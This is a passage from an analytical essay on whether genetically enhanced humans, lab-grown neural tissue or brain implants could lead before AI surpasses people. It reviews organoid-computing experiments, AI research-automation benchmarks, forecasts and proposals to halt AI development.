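Each round of redesign would take much longer for people than for machines. New people need about 25 years to grow up and learn enough to redesign anyone, so ten rounds would take 250 years. If each machine could design and train its successor in six months, ten rounds would take five years. Iterated embryo selection does not remove this difference, because the designers would become no cleverer until the children from the final round of selection grew up.

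In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) expects inherited genetic changes to produce superintelligence eventually, but over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. The biointelligence explosion he predicts depends instead on adults who rewrite their own genes. These "biohackers" would begin with single genes and move on to hundreds, testing each change in computer simulations first. They would grow new neurons from stem cells and reshape their skulls to make room for them. Each improvement would help them design the next, and each round of changes might take months instead of a generation.

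Editing an adult brain is much harder than editing an embryo. *The biological intelligence explosion* lists some of the reasons: the editing molecules can change the wrong DNA, they do not reach every cell, and the immune system attacks the viruses that carry them. Many genes involved in intelligence also do much of their work while the brain is forming, so changing them in an adult may achieve little. A program can test altered copies of itself and delete the failures, whereas a biohacker has only one brain to experiment on. Pearce grants that proper trials would take decades and that most ethics committees would refuse them. He expects people to go ahead anyway, and he expects some personal tragedies as a result.

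Redesigning biology would quickly become complicated, as one of Pearce's own examples shows. Mice with extra copies of the gene NR2B learn better, but they also seem to feel more pain. Pearce suggests that a person who made this change could add a variant of the gene SCN9A that reduces pain. Two changes have only one possible interaction, but a hundred have 4,950 between pairs alone.

Pearce relies on software to solve this problem. But software that could predict how a hundred edits would alter someone's thinking would probably have to model a working brain in great detail. Anyone who had such a model would be close to having an engineered mind, and could improve the model instead of altering a living brain.

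Good's second step raises a similar problem, because designing machines is an intellectual activity too. A commenter on the forum post expects that a moderately enhanced researcher would eventually find it easier to build an AI from scratch than to improve biology further. Pearce would disagree, since he regards digital computers as "zombies" and thinks that consciousness is fundamental to what organic minds can do. In 2012 he could point out that computers had made no progress towards consciousness. Computers have since become much more competent, whether or not any of them is conscious, which makes it harder to believe that competence depends on consciousness.

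### Three levels of redesign

Dick dismissed genetic enhancement in a single clause, saying that the structure of the human brain limits it. Whether he was right depends on how much of that structure engineers could change. The table lists three levels of ambition for changing it.

| What engineers would make | Limits that fall away | Limits that remain |
|---|---|---|
| People with the best combination of existing human variants | The luck of inheritance, harmful mutations | Skull size, blood supply, a long childhood, slow neurons, no copying |
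| People with new variants and larger brains | Skull size, the birth canal | Blood supply, a long childhood, slow neurons, no copying |
| Neural tissue without a human body | All limits set by the skull, the heart and birth | A need for warmth and nutrients, slow neurons, no copying of what the tissue has learned |

Dick's objection is strong against recombining the genetic variants people already have. Another commenter on the forum post remarks that Einstein's brain was much the same as everyone else's. Small differences between brains evidently matter a great deal, and a planet full of Einsteins would change history, but skull size, a long childhood and slow neurons would still limit them.

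The objection is weaker against new variants and larger brains, because genes build the structure that Dick had in mind. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size in about three million years. Parrots and songbirds have about twice as many neurons per gram of brain as primates do, so the human brain is not the best that living tissue can do in every respect. Birth and food also limit brain size less than they once did, because surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too big for its mother's pelvis, and food is no longer scarce in rich countries.

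*The biological intelligence explosion* suggests that a brain could use ten times as much power as ours, or 200 watts. The whole body would then use about 280 watts instead of 100, a rate that a fit person can sustain for hours during exercise.

A commenter points out that the difficulty is getting enough blood to the head. The brain already takes so much of the oxygen in its blood that it could not safely take much more, so ten times the energy would require about ten times the blood flow. An adult brain receives about 0.75 litres a minute, so it would need about 7.5 litres, which is 50% more than a resting heart pumps to the entire body. If the blood vessels could carry this much, they would also carry away the extra heat, because each litre would have to remove no more than it does now. Doubling the brain's energy supply looks much more realistic than increasing it tenfold. Either would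 be a great achievement, but the added power would be tiny compared with what is available to a data centre.

At the third level, engineers would grow neural tissue in a tank, with pumps in place of a heart. Dick's objection hardly applies, because there would be no human brain structure to get in the way. A cubic metre of such tissue would weigh as much as about 750 brains and use around 15 kilowatts. An impulse in the fastest nerve fibres would cross it in 10 milliseconds, compared with 1.5 milliseconds in a human head. A mind working at human speed could tolerate that delay, so living tissue could probably grow much larger than any skull allows.

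The tissue could not become much faster, though, because its neurons would limit its speed. Technicians could copy its genome cheaply but not what it had learned, since Hinton's point about mortal computation applies as much to a tank of neurons as to a person. Dick would have had a stronger argument if he had said that the neuron limits genetic engineering, because that objection holds at all three levels as long as engineers use anything resembling a neuron.

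### What neurons in dishes have learned

The living tissue that researchers have used to perform tasks so far is much smaller than a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons. It is either a flat culture of neurons or a brain organoid, a small ball of brain tissue grown from stem cells. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), an organoid is smaller than a peppercorn but can contain several million neurons.

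In the best-known experiment, conducted in 2022, researchers connected a culture of about 800,000 neurons (TechSpot, *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, 2026) to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The survey *Beyond Silicon* (2026) explains that electrical pulses conveyed the state of the game to the cells, a computer translated their firing into paddle movements, and further pulses gave them feedback. The culture adapted within minutes. *Dissociated Neuronal Cultures as Model Systems for Self-Organized Prediction* (2025) reports a later comparison in which, when both had little data, neurons learned faster than deep reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI by trial and error.

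Results like these need careful controls. Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues note in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* that even a lifeless hydrogel has "learned" to play Pong in a similar electrical set-up.

The most thorough test comes from the Honda Research Institute and Cortical Labs, an Australian company that sells a computer containing living neurons. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had neuron cultures steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The cells received a signal indicating whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind. The computer counted the firing in three regions of the culture, then moved the agent forward, turned it left or turned it right, depending on which region was most active relative to its usual level. The cells received regular bursts of pulses after a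 success and random ones otherwise.

The researchers tried about 1,300 ways of delivering the signals to 26 cultures, over some 4,000 hours, and found 12 that consistently produced learning. With the best settings, the cultures scored 1.18 times as high as a reinforcement-learning program in a single run of 150 steps, and 1.25 times as high in five runs of 30 steps separated by rests. Dishes without cells showed no learning. The software that translated signals to and from the cells stayed fixed during each trial, so the improvement must have come from the cells.

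This is good evidence that neurons in a dish can learn, but weak evidence that they can compete with computers. A simple program that goes forward if the smell is ahead, and otherwise turns towards it, would do the task almost perfectly. Zhou and colleagues left such programs out because they wanted to compare ways of learning. Reinforcement-learning programs often need thousands of steps, so a limit of 150 favours the cells. The cells were also slow. With the best settings, each step and its feedback took 6 to 12 seconds, or 15 to 30 minutes for 150 steps. A computer could run the same number almost instantly.

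Robbins and colleagues gave mouse organoids a harder task, balancing a virtual pole on a moving cart. They chose two neurons to receive the pole's angle and two to push the cart. Whenever the organoid's recent attempts were worse than its longer-run average, other neurons received a training signal. In adaptive training, a reinforcement-learning program chose which neurons to stimulate, based on what had helped before. The work covered 16 organoids, 38 experiments and more than 125 hours. A 15-minute session counted as proficient if about one attempt in ten lasted at least 20.5 seconds.

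| Training signal | Sessions | Proficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive throughout | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz announced the result as a rise from 4.5 to 46 per cent, but the higher figure matches separate experiments that used adaptive training throughout. In experiments that alternated between conditions, adaptive training was about five times as successful as random training, not ten times as the announced figures suggest. During 45 minutes of rest, the organoids also lost what they had gained. David Haussler, one of the researchers, thinks lasting learning will probably need organoids with several brain regions. He says the aim is to study the brain and treat its diseases, not to replace computers.

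Hashemi (2026) reports in *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip* that in February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game Doom, though not very well. Buntz (2026) points out in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* that the system also trains conventional software to translate between the game and the cells, and that this software, rather than the neurons, might be doing the learning.

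Cole replies in *doom-neuron*, his notes to the program he wrote for the demonstration, that all learning stopped when he replaced the cells' signals with random ones or with nothing. This shows that the software needed the cells, but not that the cells learned, because the software could have learned to use their responses even if they responded to each signal the same way every time. Cole also reports that play still improved when he froze the software that sends signals to the cells. A better test would also freeze the software that receives signals from them, as Zhou and colleagues did.

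In some other systems, the computer clearly does the learning. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* describes Brainoware, which sends electrical signals into a human organoid and uses software to interpret the patterns that come back. Researchers have used it to recognise speech and predict the behaviour of equations. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* tested ways of getting signals into and out of organoids, not whether organoids learn. *Non-genetic neuromodulation with graphene optoelectronic actuators* describes a four-legged robot with a human organoid in its control loop. When the robot detects an obstacle about 25 centimetres away, it triggers flashes of light on the organoid, which is more like a reflex than a skill.

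Larger pieces of tissue are hard to grow because organoids generally lack working blood vessels, so the cells in the middle starve once the ball is more than a few millimetres across. Researchers may be able to get round this by linking small pieces together. The published version of *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes two human organoids that grew bundles of nerve fibres towards each other and developed more complex activity than single or fused organoids. This is still far from a cubic metre of working tissue, but these early results are a poor guide to how far living tissue could eventually go, just as the first transistors were a poor guide to what computers would become.

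### Living tissue without people

If designed neural tissue eventually matched machines, silicon would not have replaced living tissue. But people with human bodies and human-sized brains would still no longer be the most capable thinkers, and they would find it no easier to keep up with a tank of neurons that outthought them than with a data centre.

Pearce expects "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement". He compares humanity to a child who grows up, except that the "archaic humans" become extinct. He wants our successors to be conscious descendants of ours, which he thinks only organic minds can be, but he does not aim to preserve people as they are.

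The appeal of computing with living tissue depends on why someone objects to being replaced by machines. A person who fears that machines would feel nothing has a good reason to prefer living tissue, particularly if Seth is right that only living things are conscious. But if a tank of human neurons could have experiences, it could presumably suffer too. Haussler warns that using lab-grown brain tissue as a computer would raise serious ethical issues, especially if the tissue were human. For someone who wants human beings to stay in charge, such a computer would be little better than a machine.

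Designers with this much freedom would also need a reason to keep using neurons. Low energy use or fast learning might be enough, but the designers would probably still connect distant blocks of tissue with optical fibre and store records on chips, so the result would be partly electronic from the start. Anyone who makes this version of the counterargument therefore accepts that something designed will overtake and replace evolved human brains, and disputes only how much of it would be living tissue.

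## Whether an enhanced-human stage would be temporary

Anyone who calls genetic enhancement a transitional stage predicts that enhanced people will take the lead and that they will later lose it to engineered minds. Most of the arguments support only the second prediction, including the four reasons writers give for expecting the lead to be short: human generations are long, living tissue reaches its limits before machines do, smarter people would build better machines, and enhanced people might become non-biological themselves.

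### Slow generations

Developers can replace an AI model within a year, but even with iterated embryo selection, the children would need about 25 years to grow up and learn to do research.

A defender of enhancement can reply that childhood delays improvement but does not slow its rate. Once enhancement began, a slightly better group of people would reach adulthood every year. Each group would have been enhanced with technology about 26 years old, allowing for pregnancy and 25 years of growing up. If the technology improved fast enough, each year's new adults would narrow the gap with the machines.

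But the delay is expensive. Suppose that machines and ordinary people start level on some scale of ability, that machines gain m points a year, and that each year's embryos are c points better than the last year's. After t years the machines have gained mt points and the newest adults c(t − 26). People draw level again when

t = 26c / (c − m).

If embryos improve by 3 points a year and machines by 2, enhanced adults take 78 years to catch up with machines. If embryos improve twice as fast as machines, it takes 52 years, and if they improve no faster, it never happens. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured both on a common scale, but they show that slow generations matter most when machines are already close to human ability. When Moravec dismissed genetic engineering in 1978, computers were so far behind that several generations of enhanced people might have led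 before machines caught up.

### A lower ceiling

Bostrom claims that machines have much higher ultimate limits than any enhanced cortex. This implies that machines would eventually surpass even the best possible biological brain, but it might take them ten years or ten thousand.

Ability beyond a certain level may also bring little benefit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days. If most important problems were like this, a machine far more capable than the best enhanced person might not accomplish much more.

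Mathematics does not seem to be like this, since people failed for decades to solve some problems that a more capable system then solved. Machines that only matched enhanced people could still outnumber them by being copied.

### Better builders

Bostrom also argued in The Conversation that smarter people would make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner. If 40 years of work at the ordinary pace remained when the first enhanced scientists grew up, and they tripled that pace, machines would overtake them in about 13 years.

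Smarter people might decide not to build such machines. They might understand the danger better, or be better at negotiating and enforcing a halt. But nearly all of them would have to refuse to build them. If 1,000 enhanced scientists reached adulthood and 95 per cent of them refused to work on AI, 50 would still be available to any company or government that wanted them.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that people would still be doing most of the work of building AI. AI research also depends on computing power and, increasingly, on AI itself. If machines could already do the research by the time enhanced people grew up, those people could do little to speed it up.

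### Leaving biology

The people most eager for enhancement might also be the first to want more than genetic changes can provide. An enhanced person would still age, think with slow neurons and lose everything at death. Uploading would remove those limits, so the leaders of a biological civilisation might choose to give up their biological bodies.

Some people would surely refuse to upload, if only because they doubted that an upload would have experiences. Only they would have biological children. If nine-tenths of humanity uploaded and the remaining tenth averaged three children per couple, all of whom also stayed biological, the biological population would return to its old size in about six generations. The Amish, who refuse many modern technologies, have doubled about every 20 years by having large families and keeping most of their children in the community. This is a strong objection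 to the idea that uploading would end the biological line. It is weaker evidence that biological people would keep the lead, because even a few uploaded scientists could make thousands of copies of themselves.

Uploading is also a long way off. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so mapping it at the same detail would take about 1.7 million petabytes. The map would show which neurons connect, but a working upload would also need a good model of how each type of neuron behaves. Bostrom expected that work on uploading would probably give AI researchers useful ideas about brains before it produced even a crude upload. If so, other kinds of machine would take the lead before many people could upload.

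### Dick's timetable

Dick is one of the few writers to estimate when this stage would begin and end. He places a mixed stage of cyborgs and genetically engineered humans between the biological and postbiological stages, from 100 to 1,000 years after electronic computing begins. Electronic computing began on Earth in the 1940s, so the mixed stage would run here from about the 2040s to the 2940s.

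Very little supports these dates. Dick extrapolates them from current trends, and he also writes more loosely that the change might take a few hundred or a few thousand years. The boundaries are powers of ten, which suggests he meant them as orders of magnitude.

The forecasts he relies on point to a mixed stage much shorter than nine hundred years. Moravec expected machines as complex as people within a century of 1988, and the physicist Frank Tipler wrote in 1994 that people should be able to build a machine as intelligent as a human in "about thirty-odd years". If either was roughly right, genetically engineered humans would stay ahead of machines for a few decades at most, and perhaps not at all.

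### A child conceived in 2027

A child conceived at the start of 2027 will turn 25 in the autumn of 2052. Embryo selection, as clinics offer it now, would give that child a few more IQ points. *SRG 4*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, mentions that average test scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, so the gain from embryo selection today equals one or two decades of that rise. Larger gains would take longer. If iterated embryo selection became possible in 2037 and took five years, the first people it produced would turn 25 in about 2067.

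AI has changed a great deal in much less time than that. A child conceived in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, is now three.

The most relevant measurements are of how well AI can do AI research, because progress there could speed up everything else. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. It used eight new research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran whatever experiments a model proposed, so that programming skill would not affect the outcome. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one GPU. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the standard.

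A model's score is the amount of computing the expert needs to reach a result divided by the amount the model needs to reach the same result. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The leading models' score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since.

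The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no such acceleration. Both findings can be true because results tend to level off towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score in much less time without scoring much higher.

The tasks were also easier for AI than real research is. Each provided a quick and reliable score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, the two models they tried became about half as efficient. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this is little evidence about whether people are more inventive.

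Enhanced researchers would have to compete with later AI models. Even if efficiency went back to doubling every 14 months, the best model would be about 18 times as efficient as the experts by the spring of 2030, when the child conceived in 2027 would be two years old.

Another measure of progress is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its own models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR. They calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, since February 2026. If the losses are measured in natural logarithms,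 as is usual, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among) used to fall by 2 per cent a year and is now falling by 14 per cent.

Whether the new rate will last is less clear. The forum writer gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the rate since February. That average is about twice the earlier rate, which is still an acceleration but a much smaller one.

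According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indexes do not show the break in trend that the loss data do, and METR has suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use long outputs. Commenting on the METR analysis in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have sped up only once, by about a factor of two, and at different times. That would fit a single improvement in training methods reaching the two companies in turn better than it would fit AI continually speeding up its own progress.

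Reports from Google differ too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole and said that humans remained involved, though AI had taken over some of the work. But in November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI now helps with many steps of the research while other steps still limit the overall pace.

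For the timing of an enhanced-human stage, however, AI only needs to keep improving for 26 years, whether or not its progress accelerates. The table compares the child's age with several forecasts. Two come from the AI Futures Model, which projects how quickly AI will automate its own development. Its median date for superintelligence was mid-2030, and Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that using their faster trend would move it to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. With the same change, the model's probability that better research judgement alone would set off a self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent. A simpler model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicts when AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development. The last forecast comes from a survey of AI researchers that Bostrom cited in 2014.

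| Forecast | Date | Age of a child conceived at the start of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model with the faster trend: superintelligence | Late 2028 | 1 |
| AI Futures Model: superintelligence | Mid-2030 | 2 |
| Kwa's model: 99 per cent of AI research automated | About 2032 | 4 or 5 |
| 2014 survey: even odds of human-level AI | 2050 | 22 |

The forecasts are for different things, and any of them could be wrong by years. But the child's career would begin after every date in the table, including one that researchers chose before today's language models existed.

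### Temporary, or never at all

If machines take the lead before enhanced people grow up, there will be no enhanced-human stage. The fifth premise would still hold, because it is only that genetic enhancement cannot close the gap for long, and enhancement that arrives too late cannot close it at all. But the usual description of enhancement as a transitional stage would be false.

Enhanced people could still exist without ever being the most capable minds. Parents might go on choosing embryos for health or ability long after machines had surpassed all humans, just as people still run races even though cars are faster. AI might even make strong enhancement possible by working out which genetic variants matter and how they interact. In that case, enhanced humans would come after superintelligent machines and partly because of them, which reverses the order that Dick and Bostrom had in mind.

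An enhanced-human stage remains possible because the forecasts are medians or rough central estimates, and machines could overtake people much later than they suggest. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that machines will not overtake people before 2067, and an even chance that iterated selection will have produced a substantial number of very capable adults by then. If the two were independent, the chance of a stage led by enhanced people would be 5 per cent, but they probably are not. A war or an economic collapse that stopped AI could also stop genetic research, and geneticists without good AI would make slower progress.

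AI progress would also have to stall soon for enhanced people to lead. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, enhanced people growing up in the 2050s would probably lead in most kinds of work, though they would still be using machines that could prove new theorems. If it stopped in ten years, they might not lead in any.

A deliberate halt would be better for enhancement than a stall, because governments could stop AI while continuing to pay for genetics. AI companies have begun to discuss slowing down. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and that each developer cross a limit only after reaching a certain milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve as well. He welcomed shared measures and said that AI must not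 improve itself without human oversight, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems.

Limits of this kind would give researchers time to study their models, but they would give enhanced children time to grow up only if the milestones took decades to reach. A halt that began now would have to last 26 years for the child conceived in 2027, and about 41 years for the first children of iterated selection. If it had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting 26 years and a 66 per cent chance of lasting 41. If the yearly chance of collapse were 5 per cent, those chances would fall to 26 per cent and 12 per cent.

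### Enhancement as a bridge

Some people want to halt AI development to allow time for human enhancement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, believes that people at their present level of intelligence are very unlikely to make superintelligent AI safe, and that a failure would kill everyone. In a 2023 essay for Time, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, though he was willing to consider an exception for systems trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology. He has also argued for using the time to make some people much more intelligent, in the hope that they could solve the safety problem or recognise that they had not.

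Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, and the pseudonymous writer GeneSmith have worked on how to genetically enhance people. Benson-Tilsen has surveyed the possible methods and favours engineering the genome before birth, because it has the most secure scientific basis. He also thinks that AI may take much longer than most of his colleagues expect, which would give the enhanced children time to grow up even if AI development is not halted. Before writing *How to Make Superbabies*, GeneSmith proposed editing genes in the brains of adults, who could start work at once.

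Under this plan, enhanced people would hold the lead only until there were machines that deserved it, so the stage would be temporary by design. Its supporters do not expect enhanced brains to keep up with AI for ever. They therefore accept all five premises of the argument for replacement, and dispute only whether people should let the change happen before they understand what they are building. Bostrom makes a milder version of this case, arguing that enhancement would produce more competent people, who would manage the change better.

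One objection is that the talents that help make AI safe also help make it powerful. A commenter on *SRG 4* points out that smarter people can have more dangerous ideas as well as better ones, so the overall effect on risk is unclear. Benson-Tilsen accepts that enhancement could do this kind of harm. A halt would protect against that harm only while the halt lasted, and the first enhanced adults would be best able to evade it.

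The plan also asks a lot of children who have not agreed to it and would be free to become musicians or surgeons instead. If one in twenty chose to work on AI safety, a thousand births would supply 50 researchers. Another commenter on *SRG 4* adds that even someone well above von Neumann's ability would not have time to master every field, so a few prodigies would not be enough. The programme would have to be large and begin long before anyone knew whether it worked.

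The hardest objection is that a government able to halt AI everywhere for 26 years would already have solved much of the political problem, and unenhanced researchers would have the same 26 years to work on safety. Supporters can answer that more time does not help people who are unable to solve the safety problem. That answer is convincing only if the problem is beyond unenhanced people, and there is little evidence either way, because researchers have worked on it seriously for only a couple of decades, mostly in small numbers.

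Unless AI development is halted, embryo enhancement looks like a hedge against AI arriving late. The hedge could be reasonable, since the research costs little compared with AI and would have benefits even if AI arrived early. But if the forecasts in the table are right, we can't rely on enhancement to make the first superintelligent machines safe.

### Enhancing adults directly

A way to enhance adults would remove the 26-year delay, which is the main reason to think that enhanced people will arrive too late. Drugs and supplements do not look promising. Bostrom doubted that they would do much, and one of the most optimistic suggestions in *SRG 4*'s notes on them is that creatine might add 3 IQ points. Editing an adult brain could in principle achieve more, but many of the genes involved have much of their effect before adulthood.

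Brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between the brain and a computer, might not require any change to the brain's own cells. In 2014 Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt that they would produce superintelligence. Surgery carries serious health risks. Eyes, ears and fingers already get information in and out very well, so an implant would have to work better than a screen and keyboard, which need no surgery. The brain's slowness probably comes from how it processes the information it receives. Nobody could download knowledge directly from one brain to another, because each brain represents ideas in its own way.

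Interfaces have improved a great deal since then. In 2021 researchers at Stanford reported that a paralysed man could type 90 characters a minute by imagining writing by hand. Two years later, a Stanford team decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, getting about one word in four wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Davis, reported about 97 per cent accuracy in decoding another patient's attempted speech. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a human patient the same year. Some of the device's electrode threads soon pulled out of the brain, but the company recovered the lost performance by changing the software.

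These results are remarkable for people who cannot speak or move, but they restore abilities that healthy people already have. Sixty-two words a minute is less than half the speed of ordinary speech, and a healthy typist can match it without surgery.

The results also support most of what Bostrom said. Each decoder had to learn the signals of one person's brain, as he would have expected, though software can learn them quite well. His point that the brain itself is slow has held up best. A human eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, but speech conveys only about 39 bits a second. A faster connection would do little for someone who could not think of things to say any faster.

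Implants that change how the brain works would be a better test of enhancement. In a 2018 experiment, researchers recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in patients who already had electrodes there to investigate their epilepsy. They then stimulated the region with patterns modelled on each patient's activity when remembering successfully, and short-term memory improved by more than a third. Only a few patients took part, and epilepsy often impairs memory, so the result does not show that an implant would help a healthy person as much.

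An implant could also connect a person to a powerful AI, which some people hope would let humans keep up. In the discussion of *SRG 4*, one commenter argues that a person and an AI working together would be more capable than the AI alone, because each would make up for the other's weaknesses. Another replies that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The first commenter may be right while machines have weaknesses that people do not share. After that, by Amdahl's law, the person would limit the pair's speed. If 5 per cent of the work had to pass through a human brain at its usual speed, the pair could never be more than 20 times as fast as the person alone, and the AI could go faster without the person.
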